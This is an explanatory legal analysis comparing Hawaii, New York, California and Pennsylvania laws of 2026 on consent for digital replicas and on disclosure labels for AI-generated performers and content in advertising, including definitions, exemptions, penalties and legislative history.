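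In July 2026, the law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law* that Hawaii had enacted "a virtually identical law" to New York's. The post describes a duty to disclose synthetic performers, with exemptions for audio ads, translation and expressive works. Act 247 contains no such duty or exemptions, and the word "synthetic" does not appear in it. The description fits the House's final draft, so the firm may have read an earlier version of the bill by mistake. Civil Beat's *HB 2137* (2026) has the enacted text and the superseded drafts one after another on a single page, where they are easy to confuse.

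Kelley Drye had not corrected its post as of 26 July. Recording Law's *Hawaii Deepfake Laws* (2026), a guide written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, also described the bill as requiring disclosure in advertising, although the conference committee had already removed that requirement.

Kelley Drye's post advises that an advertiser who complies with New York's law probably complies with Hawaii's. That advice is more dangerous than unnecessarily labeling a synthetic performer in Hawaii, which does little harm. A company could comply fully with New York's labeling law, imitate a tennis champion without asking him, and owe him up to $25,000 under Act 247.

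No other Hawaii act of 2026 seems to require the missing label. The most likely candidate is Act 248, which Green signed on the same day and which has the same title. It requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would think otherwise. But the act defines a companion as a system that simulates a continuing relationship with its user, remembers earlier conversations and asks unprompted questions about feelings, and a generated spokesperson in a commercial does none of these things.

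The subject index in the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Supplemental Information Relating to Bills Passed by the Hawaii State Legislature* (2026) lists only three of the year's bills under "Advertising", which cover showing total prices, labeling the local spirit okolehao, and stadium revenue. It lists House Bill 2137 under "Actions", the heading for lawsuits.

### Consent rules in the other three states

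Hawaii's rule is new mainly because it explicitly mentions AI. All four states already had a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Hawaii's right, in chapter 482P of its statutes, lasts for 70 years after death, and Act 247 leaves other remedies in place, so an estate that is too late to sue under the Act may still have a claim under the older law. It is less clear whether "likeness" in chapter 482P includes a digital replica. A bill that would have explicitly included replicas failed in 2026, according to Civil Beat's *SB 2076* (2026).

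**New York** has required advertisers since 1903 to get a living person's written permission before using their name or picture, under sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law. A parent or guardian signs for a child. The law later added the same protection for voices. A person whose name, picture or voice is used without permission can obtain an injunction and damages for the injury, plus punitive damages if the advertiser acted knowingly, but the law sets no minimum sum. The law does not mention AI, but it probably covers digital replicas, because a New York court applied it in 1984 to a Dior ad that used a lookalike of Jacqueline Onassis, and a digital replica is a closer copy. The state's Fashion Workers Act also requires a fashion model's express written approval before anyone creates or uses a digital replica of them, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

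New York requires consent from a dead person's heirs or executors, under a rule that S.8391 expanded in December 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent*. The right lasts 40 years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), and its exceptions for parody, news, biography and incidental uses resemble Hawaii's. It protects only people who lived in New York when they died. A company that violates it owes the greater of $2,000 or the estate's losses, plus any profits from the use, and may owe punitive damages.

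Section 3344 of California's Civil Code requires prior consent but does not say that it must be in writing. A parent or guardian consents for a child. An advertiser who knowingly uses someone's name, voice or likeness without consent owes the greater of $750 or the person's actual damages, plus any profits from the use, and possibly punitive damages. The loser also pays the winner's legal fees, which may discourage weak claims. Hawaii's Act provides fees only for the person suing. In California, an advertising medium can be liable if its owners or employees knew that the use was unauthorized.

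SB 1111, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds that "voice or likeness" includes a digital replica. GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which should take effect on 1 January 2027. The law also removes a 1971 presumption that an employer who incidentally used an employee's picture in an ad had not knowingly failed to get consent. The employee could rebut this by producing evidence to the contrary. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it also required a consumer warning.

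Sources also differ on when California extended liability to digital replicas. The full title of Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) suggests that an earlier law, SB 683, had already done so. But the Assembly committee did not mention digital replicas when it summarized section 3344 in June 2026, and it attributed their inclusion to SB 1111. SB 683 did add a faster remedy. If a court orders an advertiser to withdraw someone's likeness, the advertiser normally has two business days to comply.

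California protects people for 70 years after they die. During that time, an advertiser needs permission from whoever holds the rights, usually the family or someone the person left them to. The minimum award for an unauthorized ad is $750. A separate 2024 law on digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings sets a minimum of $10,000.

**Pennsylvania** also requires written consent, but its right-of-publicity statute, section 8316 of title 42, protects only people whose name or likeness has commercial value. The tennis champion clearly qualifies, but a school librarian whose face an advertiser copied from social media may not, although she could sue in Hawaii without being famous. For 30 years after a protected person's death, their heirs or chosen representatives can enforce the right. A court can stop the ad and award damages for the loss or injury, but the statute sets no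 minimum award.

Pennsylvania has a much harsher law for fraud. Act 35 of 2025 makes it a crime to use a "forged digital likeness" to defraud or injure someone. According to *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, prosecutors can charge offenders with a third-degree felony, which carries up to seven years in prison. The governor's office gave the example of a scammer who fakes a grandchild's voice to get money from an older relative. A company that clones a famous doctor's voice to sell a cure it knows to be worthless could face the same charge. A lemonade company that failed to ask the champion's permission probably would not, because prosecutors would have to prove it meant to defraud or injure someone.

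## California: a label when an invented person is prominent in the ad

Like New York's law, California's SB 1050 requires a label on synthetic performers, but only where the performer is prominent in the ad. It also covers generated voices, so the radio and podcast ads that New York exempts may need a label in California. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, adds section 17610 to the state's Business and Professions Code. It sets no starting date and lacks the urgency clause that would have put it into force immediately, so under the state's general rule it should apply from 1 January 2027.

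From then on, California will prohibit creating an ad that "prominently includes a synthetic performer" and having an advertising medium publish it without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. As in New York, the duty applies whether or not the ad misleads anyone about the product. The ad with the computer-made woman pouring detergent will need a label in both states.

### What counts as a synthetic performer

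California defines a synthetic performer as a "digital figure, voice, or representation" made at least partly with generative AI. It must create "the realistic impression" of a performance by a human being who is not recognizable as any identifiable person.

New York's definition depends on what the maker intended, whereas California requires the figure to look or sound real. At a hearing in June, Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked what harm there was in Daffy Duck endorsing a product. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that the bill would not cover Daffy Duck, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

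The definition also leaves out human figures that artists build without generative AI, however lifelike they are. That may exclude one of the legislature's own examples, Lil' Miquela. The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), describes her as a virtual influencer with 2.4 million followers who brings in about $73,920 per post. Her makers introduced her in 2016, well before today's generative tools. If they still build her with conventional graphics software, her sponsored posts will need no label under SB 1050, though they may need one in New York. The definition much more clearly covers Tilly Norwood, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) describes as a fully AI-generated "actress" who has appeared in several ads.

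### When a performer is prominent

A synthetic performer is prominent if it does any of the following:

- demonstrates or illustrates the product or service in the foreground;
- provides or voices the narration or commercial message, on or off camera;
- illustrates or reacts to the narration or commercial message.

A performer's prominence doesn't depend on how long it is on screen or how much of the picture it fills. Stadium crowds show why legislators needed to define "prominent". Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents film studios, asked whether a generated crowd would be prominent simply because it was large. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wondered what would happen if the real Jennifer Lopez were performing in front of it. Both exchanges are in another hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism*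 (2026).

Under the enacted definition, a crowd that only watches Lopez sing probably needs no label, because it is in the background and has nothing to do with the commercial message. But if she holds up a phone and praises it, and the crowd roars, the spectators are reacting to the commercial message, and that part of the definition doesn't require them to be in the foreground.

In a letter to legislators before the final vote, the technology trade group TechNet argued that counting any figure that illustrates or reacts to a message was contrary to the ordinary meaning of "prominently" (*Floor Alert*, 2026). The objection has merit. If a generated family smiles silently over breakfast while a narrator describes a mortgage, the ad needs a label because the family illustrates the message, even though it makes no claim about the mortgage. Advertisers seldom include people who have nothing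 to do with what they are selling, so the law may exempt little more than passers-by and distant crowds.

### Narrators, borrowed voices and still pictures

California clearly requires a label on an ad in which an AI-generated voice narrates footage of a car, because a voice alone can be a synthetic performer and narration always counts as prominent. It is unclear whether New York requires a label on the same ad.

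If the advertiser has cloned a real actor's voice and listeners can recognize him, the voice is a digital replica, and the advertiser needs his consent under California's publicity law instead of a label under SB 1050. If the software has blended recordings of many actors into a voice that nobody could identify, the ad needs the label. A clone of a little-known voice actor is harder to classify if his colleagues would recognize him but the public would not. SB 1050, like New York's law, leaves the meaning of "recognizable" open. An advertiser could cover both possibilities by getting his written consent and adding a label.

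An actor might also record the script for a presenter whose face and body are generated. The presenter is still a synthetic performer if viewers cannot recognize her as a particular real person, since a digital figure qualifies without a digital voice. This is less certain if she speaks with a film star's well-known voice, because the advertiser could argue that the performance is recognizably the star's. But viewers would still see someone who does not exist, and a court might well treat the figure separately from the voice.

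It is unclear whether the law covers still pictures, such as a generated model wearing a coat on a retailer's website. SB 1050 defines an advertisement as an "audio, video, or audiovisual message, statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication, or other representation". If "audio, video, or audiovisual" modifies everything in that list, a photograph is not an advertisement. If it modifies only "message", a photograph could be a "digital communication" or an "other representation". The definition of a synthetic performer suggests that stills are covered, because it mentions a "visual" performance separately from an audiovisual one. But a silent video is also visual, so the word would not be redundant even if the law excluded photographs.

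The bill's history suggests that still images are excluded. The February text began its definition with "any message". In April the bill's author agreed to insert "audiovisual" before "message", and the June text widened this only to "audio, video, or audiovisual". Legislators would have had no reason to add those words if they wanted to cover every kind of picture. The definition of an advertising medium also refers to businesses that carry "an audio or audiovisual advertisement", which does not describe a printed magazine well. A picture on a website is harder to exclude, because it is plainly a digital communication and the site may also carry video. Until a court decides, an advertiser would be wise to label still images online.

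### What the label must say

California requires the label to use words "substantially similar" to either "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted", whereas New York leaves the wording to the advertiser. The second phrase suits an ad in which every performer is generated, but it would be false if a human actor also appeared. It is also an odd fit for radio ads, which don't depict anyone.

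"Made with AI" and "AI generated" are probably not similar enough, since neither mentions a performer. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor suggested "AI generated" at the June hearing as a quick ending for short commercials. A phrase such as "AI-generated performer" has a better chance because it identifies which part of the ad is artificial.

SB 1050's test of a clear and conspicuous disclosure closely resembles the FTC's. It takes the medium into account but does not specify type size, position or time on screen. Radio stations expect the most trouble. The California Broadcasters Association told legislators that local stations run commercials of 15 to 30 seconds and cannot deliver a disclosure and the advertiser's message at the same time. Reading either statutory phrase aloud takes two or three seconds, a substantial part of a 15-second spot.

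### Ads that need no label

California exempts ads for films, games and other expressive works, much as New York does. It also lists documentaries and streaming content, and it includes audio works, so a trailer for a podcast drama with a generated character should qualify.

Another exemption covers ads in which the use of generative AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer or other accessibility features". New York's law exempts translation but not accessibility features. For example, a bank could film a human presenter and add an AI-generated sign-language interpreter. Without the exemption, the interpreter might well need a label because it delivers the commercial message.

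The word "solely" could cause difficulty if the bank also uses AI to generate the office behind the presenter. Under a literal reading, the ad would no longer use AI solely for accessibility, so the interpreter would need a label. A court could avoid that result by considering only how the advertiser used AI to make the performer, but the text does not clearly limit "solely" to that use.

### Who has to add the label

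The duty applies to any person who creates an ad and causes an advertising medium to publish it. An agency that produces a commercial and buys its airtime does both. Unlike New York's duty, California's is not limited to businesses that sell the advertised goods, so it can apply to an influencer who makes a paid post for someone else's product.

Large campaigns often divide the work. A sofa maker might hire one agency to make a commercial and another to place it. On a literal reading, neither agency has both created and distributed the ad, and the sofa maker can argue that it didn't create the ad. A court would probably decide that the sofa maker created it through its agency. The February text would have avoided this argument because it applied to anyone who used a synthetic performer, or caused someone else to use one, in creating or distributing an ad.

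### Lawsuits, penalties and prosecution

A breach of SB 1050 counts as a violation of section 17500, the central provision of California's False Advertising Law, and is enforceable through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. In May, the Reason Foundation welcomed this approach as a way to build on the state's existing advertising rules.

The attorney general, district attorneys, and some city attorneys and county counsels can sue for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the court must consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and how much money the defendant has.

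As in New York and Hawaii, nobody knows how courts will count violations. TechNet warned of penalties "per impression", or each time someone sees the ad. Counted that way, an unlabeled video with 10,000 views could cost up to $25 million. If courts instead count each version of an ad as one violation, a retailer with 50 unlabeled videos would owe at most $125,000, about half of what it could owe in New York. Judges can set a much lower sum per violation, so the highest totals are unlikely for a missing caption.

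SB 1050 also lets private people sue, which New York's law does not expressly do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that private plaintiffs must have suffered an injury and lost money because of the unfair practice. They can ask the court to stop the ad and return what they lost, but they cannot claim damages. A shopper might say she would not have bought the detergent, or would have paid less for it, if she had known the woman in the commercial was invented, and the company would reply that she got the detergent she paid for.

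An actor who lost the part to a synthetic performer would have a harder time suing. She lost a fee, but the advertiser never took that money from her, so it has nothing to return. Even if she asked only for an order against the ad, she would have to show that the missing label caused her loss. The advertiser could respond that the loss was caused by its decision to use AI, which is lawful.

The committee therefore expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases, but businesses were less sure. Patack told legislators that the right to sue would invite litigation against wealthy companies, and TechNet predicted suits over whether a label was conspicuous enough.

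A missing label can also be a crime, because false advertising under section 17500 is a misdemeanor. According to its official digest, SB 1050 expands the scope of a crime.

### What the advertiser must know

New York requires actual knowledge that an ad contains a synthetic performer. SB 1050 does not mention knowledge, but California's False Advertising Law applies where an advertiser knew, or should have known, that a statement was untrue or misleading. The enacted text of SB 1050 does not specify whether that standard also applies to missing labels.

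An agency might tell the sofa maker that it photographed a human model when it actually generated her. SB 1050 provides that a breach "constitutes" a violation of section 17500, which suggests that the sofa maker's honest mistake is no defense. If the usual standard applies instead, the sofa maker is liable only if it should have discovered the truth, perhaps because the agency charged too little for a studio shoot.

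In civil cases, the wording favors automatic liability, particularly because the Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that another law forbids. A criminal court would probably be more reluctant to convict a company that had no reason to suspect anything. Even in civil cases, an honest mistake should reduce the penalty, since the judge considers willfulness.

On either reading, advertisers benefit less from ignorance than they do in New York. A company that never asks its agency about the model could still be liable, so it has good reason to ask and to keep a written record of the answer. TechNet wanted protection for businesses that document a reasonable, good-faith decision that an ad needs no label, but the legislature did not provide it.

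### When a platform must take down an ad

An advertising medium does not have to check other companies' ads for synthetic performers. Its duty begins only after a court has found that an ad violates the law or has ordered the creator to stop publishing it. Someone must then serve the medium with the order and enough information to identify the ad. A letter from a viewer, or even from the attorney general, does not trigger the duty.

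Once the medium has the order, it must stop showing the ad in California and stop accepting payment for it as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible. A court can issue the order without a full trial, because SB 1050 expressly includes injunctions under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets courts act before final judgment. Even so, a two-week campaign may end before anyone obtains an order.

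The duty does not apply to a company that cannot remove the ad or stop its distribution. As in New York and Hawaii, the rule for media does not excuse commercials that a television network makes itself.

### How the bill changed

Senator Angelique Ashby introduced the bill on 12 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it, which in California means promoting a bill rather than introducing it. The first version covered synthetic performers made with any kind of AI or "computational techniques", however small their part. It also applied to companies that only distributed an ad.

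The MPA objected to this last point. In a letter quoted in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), it argued that streaming services could not tell which people in other companies' commercials were real. It also asked California to follow New York more closely. In April, Ashby agreed to limit the duty to creators and add the procedure for court orders. The same amendments exempted translations and audio-only ads, as New York does.

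On 8 June TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for further changes. Their letter, TechNet's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), warned that the term "computational techniques" might include color correction and image sharpening. It also criticized a rule requiring the label to appear close to the performer. Amendments three days later limited the bill to generative AI and dropped the placement rule.

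But those amendments also brought audio ads back into the bill. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, defended the change at the 23 June hearing. Podcast listeners have no picture to help them judge whether a voice is human, and Friedlander said a national radio network had already replaced its voice talent with AI on more than 100 stations. Broadcasters, TechNet and the MPA objected, and TechNet was still asking for the exemption in August.

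The witnesses disagreed about whether the June text was limited to prominent performers. TechNet's representative complained that recent amendments had removed the word "prominently", while Patack, who testified next, complained that the amendments had added it without enough explanation. Zbur and Chris Ward, who chaired the 23 June hearing, asked for a clearer definition. The legislature added one when it amended the bill in August, along with the exemption for accessibility features that TechNet had requested.

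The legislature rejected the change opponents wanted most, which would have required a label only if the performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material. It also rejected a 30-day period for correcting mistakes, a $25,000 cap on penalties and an end to private lawsuits.

The bill lost few votes over these disputes. Every Senate committee approved it unanimously, and the full Senate passed it 38–0 on 28 May. In the Assembly, the committee votes were 13–2, 9–0, 10–1 and 12–1. The full Assembly passed it 66–7 on 31 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40–0 the same day.

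### The stalled bill on AI doctors

SB 1146, by Senator Gonzalez, would have created a separate rule for health advertising. A fact sheet from the California Senate describes deepfake "doctors" on social media who attract millions of views while endorsing weight-loss supplements and other products. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill.

The April version of the bill would have required a label on ads for health products that used AI-generated or substantially AI-altered images, audio or video of a health care provider, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). The attorney general, district attorneys and anyone whose voice or likeness the advertiser had unlawfully used could have sued. The board reported in August that amendments on 11 June had simplified the disclosure, but the bill still covered digital replicas and synthetic performers.

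SB 1146 would have gone further than SB 1050. Suppose a well-known doctor agrees to let a vitamin company generate a video of her recommending its pills. She is recognizable, so she is not a synthetic performer and SB 1050 requires no label. Her consent also satisfies the state's publicity law. SB 1146 would apparently have required the company to tell viewers that the doctor on screen was a replica.

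The June version of SB 1050 would have left ads with invented health care providers to SB 1146 if both bills became law. On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1050 but held SB 1146 back, as LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) records. The final text of SB 1050 has no exception for health ads, so its ordinary rule applies to an ad with an invented doctor. Such an ad may also violate AB 489, a 2025 law against passing AI off as a licensed health care professional.

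### Hidden marks under the AI Transparency Act

Separately, the California AI Transparency Act requires developers of public generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to add a hidden mark to the images, video and audio their systems produce. As the law stood in June 2026, this requirement was to start on 2 August. The mark identifies the company and the system and records when the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible notice. Large online platforms were due to start making this kind of information available to their users on 1 January 2027, the day SB 1050 should take effect. The legislature was considering a bill to revise the Act, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

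An advertiser cannot rely on its software supplier's compliance with that Act to satisfy SB 1050. Viewers do not see the hidden mark, and the optional notice probably would not be enough because it identifies the content as AI-generated without mentioning a performer.

The marks may be more useful to prosecutors, who otherwise have to tell convincing synthetic performers from filmed actors by eye. A mark would show that a commercial contains AI-generated material, but it might not show whether AI generated the performer or only the background. A commercial might have no mark if the advertiser used a small developer's system or its own.

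## Pennsylvania: a label when AI content misleads about the product

Pennsylvania's Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act requires a label only when AI-made material gives consumers a false impression of the goods or services. For example, a hotel must label an AI image that shows its pool at twice the real size, but an ad with a computer-generated woman pouring detergent generally needs no label if it doesn't mislead consumers about the detergent. Governor Josh Shapiro signed the law, Senate Bill 806, on 22 October 2026 as Act 99, and it takes effect on 21 December.

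WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026) quotes the central sentence of the Pennsylvania measure. It forbids an advertiser to use synthetic content in a way that "creates a false consumer perception about the nature, origin or authenticity" of what it is selling, unless the ad clearly and conspicuously discloses the AI. Depending on how "false" is interpreted, the ban could cover almost any realistic AI picture of a product, or little that wasn't already illegal.

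### What counts as synthetic content

Synthetic content is an image, video, audio clip or text that AI has "significantly modified or generated" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*). The law therefore covers radio ads, as well as genuine photographs that AI has altered enough. The word "significantly" matters because many phone cameras now use AI to sharpen and brighten pictures. The bill's sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, said the law does not apply to "every minor digital edit" (WHYY, 2026, *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements*).

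Suppose, though, that a shop selling a secondhand guitar uses AI to erase a crack from the photograph. The edit changes little of the picture, but the crack may be what a buyer most needs to see. If "significantly" refers to how much of the picture AI altered, the shop may not need a label. If it refers to the effect on the buyer, the edit is significant. The second reading fits the law better because the law is about false impressions.

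The definition includes text, yet the act exempts content that is limited to text. An online listing that contains only AI-written text needs no label, even if it is misleading. The act is less clear about a false AI-written description under a genuine photograph. The exemption more likely covers only ads that contain nothing but text, since the definition would not need to include text if AI-written text were always exempt. A shop could still argue that the description itself is text-only content.

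### A false impression of the product

The act covers only false impressions of the goods or services, not a viewer's mistaken belief that an AI-generated woman in a detergent ad is human. Ads that imitate a celebrity fall mainly under other laws, including the state's publicity statute and its 2025 digital forgery law.

The answer can change when a business sells the services of its people. If a law firm with one attorney shows five AI-generated attorneys on its website, visitors will misunderstand the service because the firm is smaller than it looks. Pennsylvania would require a label for that reason, while New York might require one because the attorneys do not exist.

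In ordinary English, a product's nature is what it is, its origin is where it comes from or who made it, and its authenticity is whether it is genuine. An AI video of a grandmother knitting a sweater that was made in a factory would misrepresent the sweater's origin. The list does not include quality or price. If a restaurant used an AI picture to make a dry burger look juicy, it could argue that it misled customers only about quality, because they still got a burger. A court might reject that argument by treating a product's ingredients, size and condition as part of its nature, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

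### Two readings of "false"

In the months before the law was signed, online commenters accused several Philadelphia restaurants of using AI pictures of food in signs, social media posts and ads, according to WHYY. Some of the restaurants denied it. Djour Philly, a food influencer who reviews the city's restaurants, objects to AI images in restaurant ads because diners can no longer tell what is real. Other critics wanted restaurants to hire a local photographer, a complaint about jobs that would apply equally to accurate and misleading AI pictures.

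Whether the new law would help any of them depends on the meaning of "false", as the lawyer Libby O'Neill explains in Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026). A broad reading would require a label whenever AI depicts the product, while a narrow one would require a label only if the ad also misrepresents the product in some way beyond the use of AI.

Suppose a restaurant uses an image generator to make a picture of its shrimp fried rice, and the picture matches the dish it serves, including the number of shrimp. Customers who take the picture for a photograph are mistaken about how the restaurant made it, but not about the food. The broad reading requires a label on this picture, while the narrow reading doesn't.

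If the picture instead shows twelve shrimp, both readings require a label, but O'Neill points out that such an ad was probably already illegal under Pennsylvania's existing false advertising law and Section 5 of the FTC Act. The label would not fix the problem, because a customer who reads that AI generated the picture may still expect twelve shrimp. Act 99 expressly preserves other legal remedies, so a restaurant could comply with it by adding the label and still lose a false advertising case over the same picture.

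The narrow reading therefore seems to mean that the act adds little, although it would not be entirely redundant. The FTC has to show that a false impression is likely to affect what people buy, but the central sentence of Act 99 contains no such condition. For example, a bakery's AI video might show its bread coming out of a stone oven in a village when it is baked in a business park. If customers don't care where the bread is baked, the FTC could struggle to prove its case, but the video still creates a false perception of the bread's origin.

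The wording of the label is the best argument for the broad reading. The label discloses only that AI made or altered something in the ad. That corrects the belief that a picture is a photograph, but it does almost nothing for someone who was led to expect more shrimp than they will get. It would be an odd remedy for legislators to choose if they were worried about that second kind of deception.

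However, if legislators had wanted a label on every AI picture of a product, they could have required one without mentioning a false perception. The act refers to the authenticity of the goods, not of the picture, so the word "authenticity" gives the broad reading less support than it first seems to. One senator complained that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording in response, according to O'Neill.

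Under either reading, a restaurant would not need an AI label for a conventional food photograph, even if a stylist moved every shrimp to the top of the bowl and the photograph gave customers the same false impression as the AI picture.

### How the bill became narrower

The bill's history supports the narrow reading. In 2024 the Pennsylvania House passed an earlier bill by Representative Chris Pielli that would have required disclosure when AI had created text, images, audio or video. Fortune (2024) reported that all the Democrats voted for it and the Republicans were roughly split. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed it, partly because it was not limited to deceptive material. That bill died in the Senate.

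Pielli introduced a successor, House Bill 95, in January 2025. Pisciottano introduced SB 806 that June as an amendment to the state's general consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law. The chamber supported the Senate bill only when senators proposed to rewrite it. In *PA Chamber memo*, its lobbyist Riggleman (2026) supported an amendment that would make the bill a separate act focused on deceptive uses of synthetic content. It also added exemptions and left enforcement to public prosecutors, in place of what the memo called "expansive liability" under the consumer-protection statute. The enacted law has all these features.

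A Senate committee amended the bill on 6 May 2026, the date of the memo, and approved it 11–0. The full Senate amended it again on 10 June and passed it 48–2, according to the bill tracker PRIA.

A week later the House passed Pielli's broader bill by 124 votes to 78. House Bill 95 would have made companies disclose AI-generated imagery in ads, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads* (2026). The accurate picture of fried rice would therefore apparently have needed a label. The bill was also much more divisive, with 34 sponsors, all Democrats, and a 14–12 vote in committee, according to LegiScan's *PA HB95*.

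The Senate referred House Bill 95 to a committee on 22 June, and it seems to have gone no further. In October the House took up the Senate's bill instead. Representatives rejected two amendments, each by 100–103, and passed the bill the next day, 163–40. The House had already approved House Bill 95's rule about AI imagery in general when it accepted the Senate bill's rule about false perceptions, so a court would have some reason to think the difference in wording was deliberate.

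For those reasons, the narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. A restaurant with an accurate AI picture would still be wise to label it, because the label costs almost nothing and no court has yet interpreted the act.

### What the governor and the sponsor said

Shapiro described a much broader law than the one he signed. In a Facebook post that WHYY quotes, he wrote that any ad in the state that uses AI "must make that crystal clear". Senator Nick Pisciottano has described the law both broadly and narrowly. On the day the committee amended his bill, his office announced in *AI Transparency* (2026) that the bill would require disclosure when AI generates images, audio, video or text for selling consumer goods and services. After the law passed, he said that if AI generated an ad on Facebook, the advertiser would have to put a disclaimer at the bottom. But he also told WHYY that the law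 was specific to content that creates a false perception.

KYW Newsradio's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to mark AI-generated videos, images in advertisements* reports that his Republican co-sponsor, Senator Tracy Pennycuick, used the narrower wording from the start. O'Neill quotes a co-sponsor as similarly saying that the bill was aimed at AI content that makes a product "appear better than it is". That remark would also help a prosecutor against the restaurant with the juicy burger, because it implies that the law covers exaggerated quality.

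Courts generally give a statute's words more weight than politicians' accounts of it, especially when those accounts conflict. The broad descriptions could still cause trouble, mostly for consumers. Advertisers who rely on the governor's description will add some unnecessary labels, but diners who rely on it may assume, from 21 December, that any picture of food without a label is a photograph.

### What the label must say and where it must appear

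The disclosure must state that the ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence". Unlike California's label, it does not have to mention a performer. The act does not seem to require those exact words, but they are the safest choice because a shorter phrase might leave out something the law requires. For example, "AI-generated image" would be inaccurate for a real photograph that AI had only altered.

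The label must appear when the ad first presents the synthetic content. If a commercial shows the generated fried rice after three seconds, a caption at the end comes too late. The label must also be in the same medium as the content, so a radio ad needs a spoken one. This rule is harder to apply to a television commercial in which a generated voice makes the misleading claim over genuine film. The rule suggests that the label should be audible, and an advertiser could avoid the question by both showing it and reading it aloud.

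Pennsylvania also requires the label, where technically feasible, to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" from the content. New York and California have no close equivalent. A restaurant that posts its picture on Instagram and mentions AI only in the caption probably hasn't met this requirement, because anyone can save the picture and share it without the caption. A label in the image itself is easy to add and would survive most sharing, though it could be cropped out if it sits at the very edge.

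The act also defines "clear and conspicuous" for each format. Spoken disclosures must be loud and slow enough to understand, and on-screen ones must stay up long enough to read. In print, the type must stand out from the background. Stanciuc notes that print includes brochures and point-of-sale displays, so a restaurant could need to label a poster beside its cash register as well as its online ads.

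### Ads that need no label

Besides text-only content, the act exempts anything evidently fictional, as well as parody, satire, commentary and criticism. A talking shrimp that recommends the fried rice is evidently fictional. The exemption makes little difference to the shrimp itself, since it wouldn't mislead anyone about the dish. It matters more if the shrimp is standing beside a realistic bowl that contains twice as much food as customers will get. The restaurant could claim that the whole scene is fictional, but a court would probably consider the bowl separately, because the exemption would be very easy to abuse if one cartoon character exempted every picture of the product around it.

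The exemptions Stanciuc lists for Pennsylvania do not include one for expressive works, as New York's and California's do, but Pennsylvania would rarely need one. A game's trailer can show AI-generated characters without a label as long as it represents the game accurately. If the trailer uses AI to show much better graphics than players will see, it would need a label even if the characters appear in the game.

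### What the advertiser must know

Reports differ on whether an advertiser can break the law by accident. Stanciuc writes that advertisers may not "knowingly, recklessly or wilfully" run a misleading ad without a label. The prohibition that WPXI quotes contains none of those words. Pielli's 2024 bill applied only to people who posted AI content knowingly or recklessly, so legislators had a model for such a condition.

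The prohibition as written depends on an ad's effect on consumers, regardless of what the advertiser knew. A restaurant could breach it even if it honestly believed that its agency had photographed the food. Only a condition elsewhere in the act, such as in its penalty provisions, could change that, and such a condition would more naturally limit who has to pay than what the law forbids. Until a court says otherwise, it is safer for advertisers to assume that an honest mistake is not a reliable defense. That makes Pennsylvania's rule stricter than New York's, which requires actual knowledge.

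An advertiser may also misjudge how people will understand an ad. A furniture shop might use AI to place its real sofa in an imaginary living room, without realizing that the room makes the sofa look a foot longer. The shop knows it used AI but doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The prohibition still seems to apply if buyers are misled about the sofa's size.

### Who is responsible

The act covers an advertiser that creates and distributes an ad, or causes someone else to do so. A brand that hires an agency and pays for the airtime is therefore responsible, and the act makes this clearer than the New York and California laws do. The agency's own responsibility is less certain because an agency that sells nothing to the public may not be an "advertiser".

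Television stations and websites that only carry other companies' ads appear to be safe from liability, since they neither create the ads nor cause anyone else to create them. Pielli's bills protected them more explicitly. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2023 HB1598 Amended* (2023), the text of the 2024 bill, exempts broadcasters, publishers and internet providers that publish a deceptive ad in good faith without knowing it is deceptive. House Bill 95 likewise protected media companies that unknowingly carried an unlabeled ad.

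### Penalties and enforcement

The attorney general or a district attorney can ask a court to stop an ad, or bring a civil case. The court can impose a fine of up to $3,000 per violation and award damages, attorney fees and court costs, according to PRIA. If each version of an ad counted as one violation, a retailer with 50 unlabeled and misleading videos could be fined up to $150,000. That is a little more than the maximum for 50 versions in California and well below the maximum in New York, but Pennsylvania's fines apply only if the ads mislead customers about the product.

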